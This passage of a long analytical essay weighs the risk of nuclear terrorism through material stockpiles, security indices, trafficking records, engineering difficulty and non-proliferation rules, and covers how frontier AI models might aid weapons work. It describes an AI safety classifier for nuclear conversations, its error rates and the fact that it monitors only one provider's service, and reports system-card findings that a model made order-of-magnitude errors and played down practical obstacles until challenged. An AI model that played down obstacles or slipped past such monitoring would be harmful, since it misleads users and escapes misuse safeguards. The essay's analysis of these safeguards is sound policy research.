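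Of the plutonium not available for weapons, the United Kingdom owns 116.8 tonnes, Russia about 106, France 99.5, the United States 49.4 and Japan 44.4. (IPFM prints 116.1 tonnes for Russia, but the amounts it lists add up to 106.1, which also fits the world total.) Some of this plutonium is guarded outside the country that owns it. Nearly half of Japan's is in Britain, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

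Only government promises keep some of this material out of weapons, and such promises have weakened. Russia had pledged to dispose of 25 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme under an agreement with the United States, but formally left that agreement in October 2025. In May 2025 the United States ended its own programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. France has announced that it will use material from retired warheads in new ones if it needs to. None of these changes directly gives plutonium to thieves, but the American decision could spread the material over more sites and give more employees access to it.

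Less than a tenth of the total is under IAEA safeguards, the European Union's equivalent or bilateral monitoring, and this includes 15 tonnes in Russia that IPFM doubts American monitors still visit. Safeguards formally cover all the highly enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons, but the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) notes that the IAEA's board was still demanding access to Iran's nuclear sites in June 2026. Where inspectors keep accounts, they can find out that material is missing. For the rest, outsiders have to trust the owner to notice a loss and report it.

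### Who has given it up

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Nunn's non-profit, lists 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. Nine of them have nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States hold 79 per cent of the world's material, according to NTI (2026). States without nuclear weapons own about 51 tonnes, or 3 per cent, and nearly all of that is Japanese plutonium.

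More countries used to hold weapons-usable material. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014) reported that 25 countries still had it, and that seven others (Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam) had removed all or most of theirs since 2012. Removals then slowed. NTI's *As final head of state nuclear security summit approaches* (2016) added only Uzbekistan to those seven, and NTI (2020) found that no country had removed all of its material since 2016.

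Most of this work dealt with civilian highly enriched uranium, which many countries had received as fuel for research reactors. Typically, engineers convert the reactor to run on less enriched uranium, or the operator shuts it down. The old fuel then goes back to the country that supplied it, or a plant dilutes it until it no longer counts as highly enriched.

Removal has hardly changed the world total of highly enriched uranium. Only about 4 of the 1,240 tonnes are now in states without nuclear weapons. But if Bunn's model is right, emptying a small, badly guarded store can matter more than shrinking a huge one. Removal is also the only measure that can't weaken over time, because a country without the material no longer has to rely on its guards' pay, its politics or the honesty of its staff to keep it safe. For this reason, Ukraine's decision to give up its material looked fortunate after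 2014.

By contrast, NTI's *Nuclear Security Conditions are Regressing in Dozens of Countries* (2023) found that civilian plutonium stocks were growing quickly, mostly through commercial extraction from used fuel. Russia's declared civilian stock, for instance, rose from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes in the latest year for which IPFM has figures. Many governments have agreed to phase out civilian highly enriched uranium, but governments have never made a similar agreement on civilian plutonium, which some see as a fuel for future reactors.

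### Rules without inspectors

Countries protect nuclear material mainly under their own laws. The main treaty, the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, at first dealt chiefly with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, also requires members to protect the material they use and store at home, and to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage.

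The amended treaty sets principles and lets each government decide what they require in practice. It created no inspectorate. The IAEA publishes more detailed recommendations, which it is about to revise, and sends experts to review a country's arrangements if the government invites them. A government can therefore formally comply with the treaty without any outsider ever having seen its vaults. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published account of a site's defences would help a thief, but it means other countries must take a great deal on trust.

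NTI reports that 47 countries have yet to ratify the amendment. Most countries have no weapons-usable material to steal, so that number alone is a poor measure of the danger. At a review conference in 2027, members can compare what they have done and press the remaining countries to ratify.

The most serious attempt to get governments to guard this material better was a series of four summits that President Barack Obama began in 2010. More than 50 heads of government took part. In *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, Neakrase (2026) credits the summits with concrete steps against theft and sabotage, but finds that momentum has faded since the last one in 2016. Existing institutions were supposed to continue the work but have struggled to do so.

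Progress slowed before the summits ended, so their ending does not fully explain why it stopped. Seven countries gave up their material in the two years before January 2014, but only one did in the next two. NTI found no improvement between 2014 and 2016 in several basic areas, including protection at sites, accounting for material and measures against dishonest staff. Perhaps the willing countries had acted early, and the rest had stronger reasons to keep their material. If so, another summit would achieve less than the first ones.

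Russia and the United States have also stopped working together. In 2006 they founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which grew to 89 members and then paused after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania set up a forum to replace it, which has 63 members according to NTI's blog post on its latest index (NTI, 2026). Russia, China and India are not members.

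### The security index

NTI has published an index of nuclear security every two or three years since 2012. It produces the index with Economist Enterprise, a research business, using only public information. One ranking compares how the 22 countries with weapons-usable material protect it from theft. Another scores 154 countries on their support for international efforts, and a third covers sabotage.

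NTI's 2023 edition, *Restore forward progress on nuclear security*, was the first to find that conditions had got worse. The median score of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points out of 100. Eleven of them had become less open with other countries about their nuclear security, and political instability and other risks had increased in 12. Eight had added to their stocks since 2020, including Pakistan, which NTI had named the most improved country in the previous edition for its new security regulations.

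The latest edition, from September 2026, reports a "dramatic deterioration" in both Russia and the United States. NTI lowered Russia's score mainly because Russia had suspended international cooperation and was producing more weapons-usable material. The American score fell further than any country's ever had between two editions, partly because the United States had also suspended cooperation, but mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, had lost some of its independence.

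These are reasons for concern, but they do not show that American or Russian material is now easier to steal. Most American weapons-usable material belongs to the government's weapons complex, over which the commission has little authority. An index built from public documents can show whether a country has a law, a regulator or a treaty obligation, but not how well its security works in practice. A secretive country with excellent security may therefore score lower than it deserves, and a country where excellent regulations are widely ignored may score higher than it deserves.

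NTI also campaigns for governments to pay more attention to the subject. That is a reason to be more careful with its use of words such as "dramatic", but not to distrust its counts of laws and treaties, which others can check.

The findings about insiders are more troubling than the scores. NTI points out that almost every known case of nuclear theft or sabotage involved somebody with permission to be there, such as a guard, a contractor or a member of staff. Yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour. After somebody sabotaged a European power station in 2014, a seven-year investigation confirmed that an insider was responsible but never found enough evidence to charge anyone.

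Only 12 of the 50 countries require yearly cybersecurity assessments at such sites. Thirty-three hold joint exercises between a site's own guards and the police or soldiers who would come to help, but only 21 hold them every year. No country has introduced a requirement for these exercises since 2023.

NTI identifies 12 countries that have kept improving their own security while helping other countries. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium is still slowly shrinking, even though several countries are adding to theirs.

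### Whether the threat has grown

Guards need to be good enough for the thieves they face, so a fixed standard of security can become inadequate without anything changing at the site. Roecker, in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, argued in 2025 that this is happening. Roecker, who runs NTI's work on nuclear materials, thinks attention to nuclear security is at its lowest in decades, while five developments are making the threat harder to manage:

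- more interest in nuclear terrorism among violent ideological groups
- more sophisticated attacks by non-state groups
- closer ties between such groups and governments
- the spread of nuclear energy to new countries
- artificial intelligence, which could help either the attackers or the guards

Roecker cites Hamas's assault on Israel in October 2023 and the Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 as examples of the growing sophistication of attacks. Both killed many people, and the Hamas assault took years to plan. But neither group was trying to get nuclear material, and attacking a concert hall takes different skills from stealing nuclear material from a vault. These attacks are better evidence that armed groups can surprise a capable state than that they could steal uranium from one.

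The strongest example is a US soldier who belonged to the Order of Nine Angles, a group that admires both Hitler and bin Laden. He passed classified details about a military base to fellow extremists so that they could attack his own unit, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to 45 years in prison. He had joined the army to further the group's aims, so employers who look only for signs that a trusted colleague has changed would miss an insider like him. They also need to vet people before hiring them. NTI found that vetting and similar measures remain weak or absent in most of the countries it studied.

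More than two dozen countries without nuclear power stations are considering them. Whether a new station adds to the material that thieves could use depends on its fuel, and most stations run on uranium that is far below weapons grade.

### The dispute over HALEU

The most common power reactors today use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235. Many designs for small reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), with between 10 and 20 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched only from 20 per cent, so IPFM's totals exclude HALEU, and the strictest rules for protecting material do not apply to it.

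In June 2024 five specialists, including Richard Garwin and IPFM co-founder Frank von Hippel, argued in *Science* that this line gives false comfort. According to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that employs one of the five, they concluded that if HALEU became an ordinary commercial fuel, countries could acquire and process it freely and would be "only days away from a bomb", leaving other governments almost no time to respond. The five wanted the US government to commission a new review of the risks, and suggested a lower limit on enrichment for reactor fuel.

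The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear scientists and engineers, replied that making an explosive from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It thought the United States would be unwise to redefine HALEU on its own, and accused the article of assuming the outcome of the review before the review began.

The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Something "impossible with some types of fuel" may still be possible with others. The five specialists' most alarming sentence is about governments, which have laboratories and factories, while the society's answer is about how difficult the task is in general. Both could be right if the danger were limited to a few competent states using a few types of fuel.

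The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American weapons stockpile, took roughly this position. Its head, Jill Hruby, answered the article in a letter that the agency published in January 2025 (NNSA, 2025). IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that Hruby thought the risk depended on the particular reactor and fuel, and that she was finalising plans for a National Academies study. A study is a sensible way to settle a technical disagreement, but it would be more useful before companies build reactors around the fuel, because any new limit would be expensive afterwards.

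At present, theft of HALEU by a non-state group is less of a concern than theft of material that everyone agrees is weapons-usable. But if critics are right that HALEU is weapons-usable too, governments would have to guard a new commercial fuel far more heavily, and the number of countries with weapons-usable material could rise again after years of falling.

### What is known to have escaped

The best public record of lost and stolen material is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. It covers theft, illegal possession, smuggling, attempted sale and improper disposal of all types of radioactive material, most of which could never produce a nuclear explosion. The 145 participating states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material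 of any kind. Typical cases involve radioactive sources from hospitals or industry, or contaminated scrap metal.

The IAEA sorts incidents by intent. Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals:

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 |
| Undetermined | 1,120 |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 |

Very few of the trafficking cases involved weapons-usable material. IAEA's *ITDB factsheet 2019* (2019) counts 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. An older IAEA summary had counted 18 such cases by 2004, the number Allison cited against Mueller. The later total is probably lower because the agency had become stricter about what it classed as trafficking. Most of the seizures were of grams, but a few were of kilograms, the last in 1994.

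That date supports Allison and Bunn. The kilogram seizures came in the years just after the Soviet collapse, when control of the material was weakest, and stopped as governments spent money on securing it. The IAEA also reports a long-term decline in incidents involving nuclear material. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if guards made no difference, although a handful of cases is weak evidence.

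Incident counts for a single year mean little. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, and IAEA (2025) considered three of them likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025 only because some states reported older cases. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything that year.

A more basic problem is that seizure records leave out the thefts that succeeded. Assuming each of the 14 seizures came from a separate theft, there were about 28 thefts if the authorities recover half of all stolen material, and about 140 if they recover a tenth. Nobody can tell from the database which estimate is closer, because unnoticed thefts go unreported. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded, and finds it hard to describe an illicit nuclear market.

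Allison pointed out to Mueller that nobody had reported the seized material missing, so the absence of reported losses is poor evidence that nothing else is gone. According to the IAEA, some sellers also said their material was a sample of a larger quantity. They may have been lying, since people in this trade also try to sell harmless material as radioactive, but officials cannot assume that every such seller was.

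A large hidden market in weapons-usable material is unlikely. Most traffickers have been opportunists after money, with little planning or technical skill, although Physics Today notes a few better organised cases in the past decade. If large amounts had been circulating since the 1990s, some would probably have reached a determined buyer by now, and Bunn knew of no case that had come close to that. This evidence doesn't rule out a single theft by competent people who had no need to advertise the material.

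The record also cannot settle the argument between Allison and Mueller, because both can explain the same few cases. Kilograms of weapons-usable material left official custody in the early 1990s, and no explosion followed. Allison can answer that the authorities recovered it before anyone could use it, while Mueller can answer that finding a real buyer is one of the steps at which such schemes fail.

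Nearly every publicly documented theft of weapons-usable material depended on someone whom the state or the operator had already given access. Lone actors and groups without such a helper appear to have gained access to the material very rarely.

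## Whether a small group could do the engineering, with or without AI

Bunn used an illustrative figure of 40 per cent for the chance that a group with enough weapons-usable material would turn it into a working explosive. Sceptics would put the chance far lower. No non-state group is known to have tried with real material, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the judgement of specialists, an experiment on paper, and the difficulties of groups and governments that wanted a bomb.

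### What specialists concluded

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1977 study, *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, is the usual starting point. It concluded that a small group could possibly make a crude nuclear device, even if none of its members had ever seen secret documents, and that there was a clear possibility the device would produce a significant explosion. These are judgements about what could happen, although people sometimes cite them as proof that the engineering is easy.

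Ten years later, five former Los Alamos specialists took up the question in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* They included Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, and the bomb designer Theodore Taylor. They concluded that a group could build a weapon if it met several demanding conditions at once. They thought it would almost certainly need at least three or four specialists and might well need more. If they were right, a lone person with the material would very probably fail.

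These opinions deserve weight because they come from people who had worked on real weapons. But experts can forget how hard their skills were to learn. Secrecy also prevented these experts from publishing the details behind their conclusions, so outsiders cannot check their reasoning. That is one reason Allison and Mueller could interpret the same experts so differently.

### The Nth Country Experiment

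The US government had already tried to answer part of the question by experiment. From May 1964 to April 1967, the laboratory at Livermore in California, one of the two American centres of weapon design, paid physicists to try to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names them as Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, who all had new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. The "Nth country" was whichever government might be next to get the bomb.

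They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. One participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published newly declassified records of the project, officials concluded that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

The result is good evidence that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s. Much more information is public now, and computers are much more powerful. But the officials' conclusion was about governments, which can employ people openly, train them and give them years to work. The physicists had salaries, a library and no reason to fear arrest. They could also describe an experiment and have the laboratory's own weapon experts estimate its result, which no terrorist group could count on.

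Nobody built the design, either. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), thinks designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material and assembling a device without dying. He suspects a more experienced team could have been "a different story", though he calls this a hunch. One team's success also doesn't show how often such teams would succeed. If the laboratory had hired ten teams and nine had failed, the officials would have reached the same conclusion about what was possible, but Bunn's 40 per cent would look too high.

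### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader Shoko Asahara prophesied an apocalyptic war, had more money than any other group known to have wanted a nuclear weapon. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Its tens of thousands of followers, many of them in Russia, included university-trained scientists. It looked for a weapon in Russia when control there was weakest, and also hoped to find its own uranium. It obtained neither a weapon nor weapons-usable material.

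The cult turned to biological and chemical weapons instead. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of how the cult developed these weapons. They found that its strict hierarchy, in which nobody questioned Asahara, helped it start ambitious projects but also let misguided ones continue. Aum restricted the secret work to a small circle of trusted members, which limited the skills it could draw on. Its several attempted biological attacks killed nobody.

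The Japanese authorities were slow to investigate a registered religion, and Aum worked for years with little interference, so police pressure does not explain these failures. Many of the barriers on Mueller's list depend on suspicious neighbours or a police search. Aum therefore had unusually favourable conditions, and it still did badly at almost everything except chemistry. Because it never reached the nuclear engineering, its case is evidence about how such organisations manage difficult technical work and how willing they are to switch to something easier.

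Al-Qaeda had less money but more experience of violence. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported a CIA estimate that the group had been spending about $30 million a year, and put the cost of the attacks at no more than $500,000. Al-Qaeda was seriously interested in nuclear weapons. It tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, apparently from swindlers, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The two Pakistani scientists who met him in August 2001 had worked in their country's nuclear programme but were not bomb designers.

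The physicist David Albright examined documents that al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan and judged that its nuclear work was at an early stage. He thought the group might eventually have succeeded if it had kept its sanctuary there. The American invasion in late 2001 scattered its leaders and ended whatever programme existed. A group in hiding finds it hard to keep a team of specialists together, and al-Qaeda's leaders had other plots that needed less time and expertise.

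Both groups failed before they had anything to build with, so neither case can show whether Bunn's 40 per cent is right. The cases fit his emphasis on material and Mueller's emphasis on organisation equally well. They count against the common assumption that money and determination are enough to produce competence, because Aum had plenty of both and for several years hardly anyone was trying to stop it.

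### Governments that struggled

Governments have had trouble too. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before and after 1970. All seven earlier projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. The later countries did worse even though they knew that a bomb was possible and had far more published science to work from.

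Hymans attributes later projects' difficulties partly to export controls and diplomacy, but mostly to bad management. In his account, the early projects worked because political leaders left their scientists alone. Many later leaders ruled through fear and favouritism. They demanded quick results and changed priorities, which drove professionals away or taught them to hide problems.

Iraq and Libya are the clearest examples of states that tried for years to build a nuclear weapon and failed. Iraq employed thousands of people over a decade and had no weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its programme in 1991. Libya tried for some 30 years and bought equipment from A.Q. Khan's network, but much of it was still in crates when Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003. *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's history of both programmes, traces the failures to Saddam Hussein and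 Gaddafi weakening their own states, which left them without institutions that could tell them what their scientists were really achieving.

These failures do not apply directly to a terrorist group, because most of the governments' difficulties were with making the material, and a group that had stolen it could skip that step. Governments also wanted dependable weapons that they could store and deliver, while a group might settle for one crude device. South Africa did build six weapons in secret with a fairly small programme, though its engineers had the support of a modern industrial economy. Hymans's argument about management still applies, because a secretive group under a domineering leader resembles Libya's weapons programme more than it resembles Los Alamos.

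### Skill that nobody has written down

Progress may also be slow because documents leave out important knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning what a skilled person can do but cannot fully put into words. A cook can follow a bread recipe exactly and still produce a bad loaf, because the recipe doesn't include everything bakers learn through practice.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapon designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement that newcomers acquired over years beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that later national programmes were seldom quicker than the Manhattan Project, although they could learn from its published results. They concluded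 that if designers stopped practising for a generation, the world might partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

The United States has since lost some of this knowledge. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons complex no longer knew how to make one material for an existing warhead. The complex had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records, and nearly all the staff who understood the process had left. Relearning the process delayed the warhead's refurbishment, even though the complex had the original specifications, samples of the finished material and ample money.

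This argument has limits. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed made compact, reliable and highly efficient weapons, and a crude device would need less of their skill. Computers can now calculate some of what they learned by hand, and a group could also recruit someone with the relevant experience. A lack of hands-on skill therefore makes a group more likely to fail, but does not rule out success. Written advice, whether from a library or an AI, should help least with this part of the task.

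### How capable the newest AI models are

By late 2026, AI models could do much of the intellectual work of a professional scientist or engineer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a model that had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI's demonstrations included a circuit board and a car transmission.

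An assistant with these abilities would probably shorten the reading and calculation that took the Livermore physicists three years. Its effect on the rest of the job is harder to judge, because nobody has published an experiment testing AI assistance with nuclear weapons work. The nearest public evidence is from biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the developer's account of how it tested the models before release, describes one such exercise. Teams of biologists, each with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Some teams included specialists in plant disease, and others had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought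 the task would have been impossible without the model.

If that result also held for nuclear engineering, a group might need fewer specialists than the five Los Alamos veterans thought. The same system card gives reasons to doubt this. The model made mistakes of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Its answers described practical obstacles as unimportant until users challenged it. Knowledgeable users caught more of these errors, while others carried them into later work. When Anthropic's own science and engineering fellows used the model in a test of weapons risk, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical steps.

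The next version did somewhat better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of its system card, quotes the results of a later planning exercise. Graders estimated that a team would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with an earlier model. But no biology plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that the latest improvement probably did not cross a dangerous threshold. He expects somebody to find a way round these weaknesses eventually, and is not convinced that such exercises would give warning of it.

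All of this concerns plans on paper, as the Nth Country Experiment did. Anthropic's electronic devices worked, so AI engineering can produce things that work when built. But engineers can test a circuit and correct it if it fails, while a group with only one crude nuclear device could not test it first, so any error that nobody on the team was qualified to notice would remain.

### What developers disclose about nuclear risk

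The newest system cards contain little about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has long sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's own behaviour, but no section on nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card has no section on them either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, assesses dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's 2025 safety framework, which predates its Gemini 4 models, included nuclear weapons but put them under a single threshold with chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

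Anthropic used to name the nuclear risk more prominently. Its 2025 safety policy set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The 2026 version refers to chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford. Testing may have continued, but a reader of the company's main safety documents would learn almost nothing about the nuclear risk.

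Since 2024, NNSA staff have tested Claude models in a secure setting by trying to get dangerous information out of them. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported at the time that Anthropic had disclosed no findings. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it did not publish the results and that the agency gave it only high-level scores and guidance.

There is a sound reason for this, since a detailed account of what a model got right would confirm secret information to every reader. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a project of the industry body for leading AI developers, likewise releases material only after experts have reviewed it for such hazards. But without those details, the public cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or did worrying things that the company later fixed. An agency could publish a broad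 verdict, such as whether a model had helped novices more than a library would, without revealing any physics.

Even insiders may find a reassuring result hard to interpret. Commercial models should not have seen classified designs in training, so a model might reveal nothing dangerous in the agency's tests because it lacks the information rather than because its safeguards work. A later model that could work out the missing information might need safeguards that the earlier tests had never really challenged.

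### The classifier

The best-documented precaution is a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. It sorts conversations automatically, much as an email program sorts spam. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list so that people outside government could use it. Anthropic then built the classifier and refined it using the agency's comments.

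The agency had secrets to protect and the company had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the filter on artificial conversations instead of real ones. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent of the harmful conversations as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

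If the filter made no mistakes on harmless conversations and was wrong about 5.2 per cent of harmful ones, an overall error of 3.8 per cent means that about 73 per cent of the 300 examples were harmful, or roughly 220 harmful and 80 harmless. The lack of false alarms among those 80 is encouraging, but it is still consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent.

In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If the filter had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and screened 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 worrying ones, it would flag about 1,000 of the innocent conversations and 95 of the worrying ones. Only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

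The filter raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The filter also flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who were posing as dangerous users and didn't know about the filter. Anthropic concluded that it worked well in practice, but published no detection rate for real conversations. The company could hardly have calculated one, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the filter missed.

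A serious weapons project would presumably involve many conversations, so a filter would have more than one chance to detect it. Unlike a library book, the filter can also alert people. Its main limit is that Anthropic can monitor only its own service. Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, but other developers are free to decline.

### Advice without material

AI cannot supply uranium, so in Bunn's model even the best engineering advice from it adds nothing to the risk from a group that has no chance of getting the material.

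The effect of good advice on a group that might get the material depends on how hard the engineering is without it. If AI made success at that step certain and Bunn's other inputs stayed the same, his ten-year risk would rise from 29 to about 60 per cent. That is the most it could rise, because he already gave groups a fair chance of success. If the sceptics are right and only, say, one group in a hundred could manage the engineering, AI that made it one in ten would raise the ten-year risk from under 1 per cent to about 8. Whether AI makes the engineering easier should therefore matter most to people who have not worried about nuclear terrorism because they think the engineering is so hard.

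Good advice would also make guarding the material more valuable. On Bunn's figures, halving a group's chance of getting the material lowers the ten-year risk from 29 to 16 per cent. If the engineering were certain to succeed, the same halving would lower the risk from 60 to 35 per cent, a reduction nearly twice as large.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on workshops that the industry body held in 2025 with a non-proliferation centre in Vienna. The nuclear specialists who took part also thought that the main obstacle for a malicious actor was getting high-quality material, not knowledge. They worried more that AI could help someone plan theft or sabotage, for example by combining scattered public information or deceiving staff. They expected AI to speed up existing threats rather than create new ones, and suggested that testing the defences of nuclear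 sites might be more useful than testing the models.

That last suggestion suits the commercial interests of the Forum's members, who build the models. The workshops also excluded weapons development, because the participants could not have assessed it without classified information. The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and they cannot rule out that AI makes the engineering easier. But they agree with the National Academies committee, which had no products to defend, on the importance of the material.

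The division between advice and material is less clear for a government, which could use advice to make its own material. AI will not end the fear and favouritism Hymans describes, but it could replace some of the experts such governments lack or drive away. Eventually, models able to solve open problems in physics might also help find easier ways to produce the material, which is the kind of change Bostrom fears.

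Anthropic has a risk category that could cover this: AI that can greatly accelerate the work of large research teams. The company gives weapons development as one example. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, partly because the model had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's own AI research for a sustained period. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI had made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. Both the doubling and METR's estimate refer to software research, where experiments need only computers. Nuclear engineers have to wait for physical plants and materials, so AI that doubled the pace of software research could speed up their work much less.

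## What the non-proliferation controls require and whom they bind

If obtaining weapons-usable material is the main obstacle to building a bomb, the rules about who may make, hold and sell it matter more than secrecy about designs. Since the 1960s governments have agreed on five main sets of such rules, all of which place duties on governments. The rules affect a terrorist group or a lone person only if a government turns them into law and enforces that law.

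| Control | Whom it binds | What it requires | Where it acts on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 parties | Most must never acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers must not hand them over | A government's decision to seek or share a weapon |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Treaty members without nuclear weapons | Declare all nuclear material and accept inspection | Material a government already has |
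| Additional Protocol | States that choose to accept it | Give the IAEA more information and access | Material a government might make in secret |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | 48 governments, by political promise | Refuse some nuclear exports and attach conditions to others | Making the material, and some of the engineering |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Outlaw weapons work by non-state groups and control related goods | Every step, through national law |

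### The treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The "nuclear-weapon states" are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anybody or help other countries make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

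The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and the first three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The other members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid, and the figure of 191 still includes North Korea. In practice, four of the nine nuclear-armed states do not accept the treaty's limits.

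Members can get close to a weapon without breaking the treaty. It does not limit how far a country may enrich uranium or how much plutonium it may extract, provided that the purpose is peaceful and the IAEA can inspect the material. Japan's 44 tonnes of plutonium are therefore legal. The treaty also does not regulate who may order a nuclear strike, so it places no limit on the American president's sole authority to do so.

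### Safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol

Every treaty member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The government declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. The agreements allow a state to use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia is negotiating such an arrangement.

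Almost every country with this duty has now fulfilled it. Three members had no agreement in force in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). They were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, judging by the list in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. That appears to leave only Equatorial Guinea.

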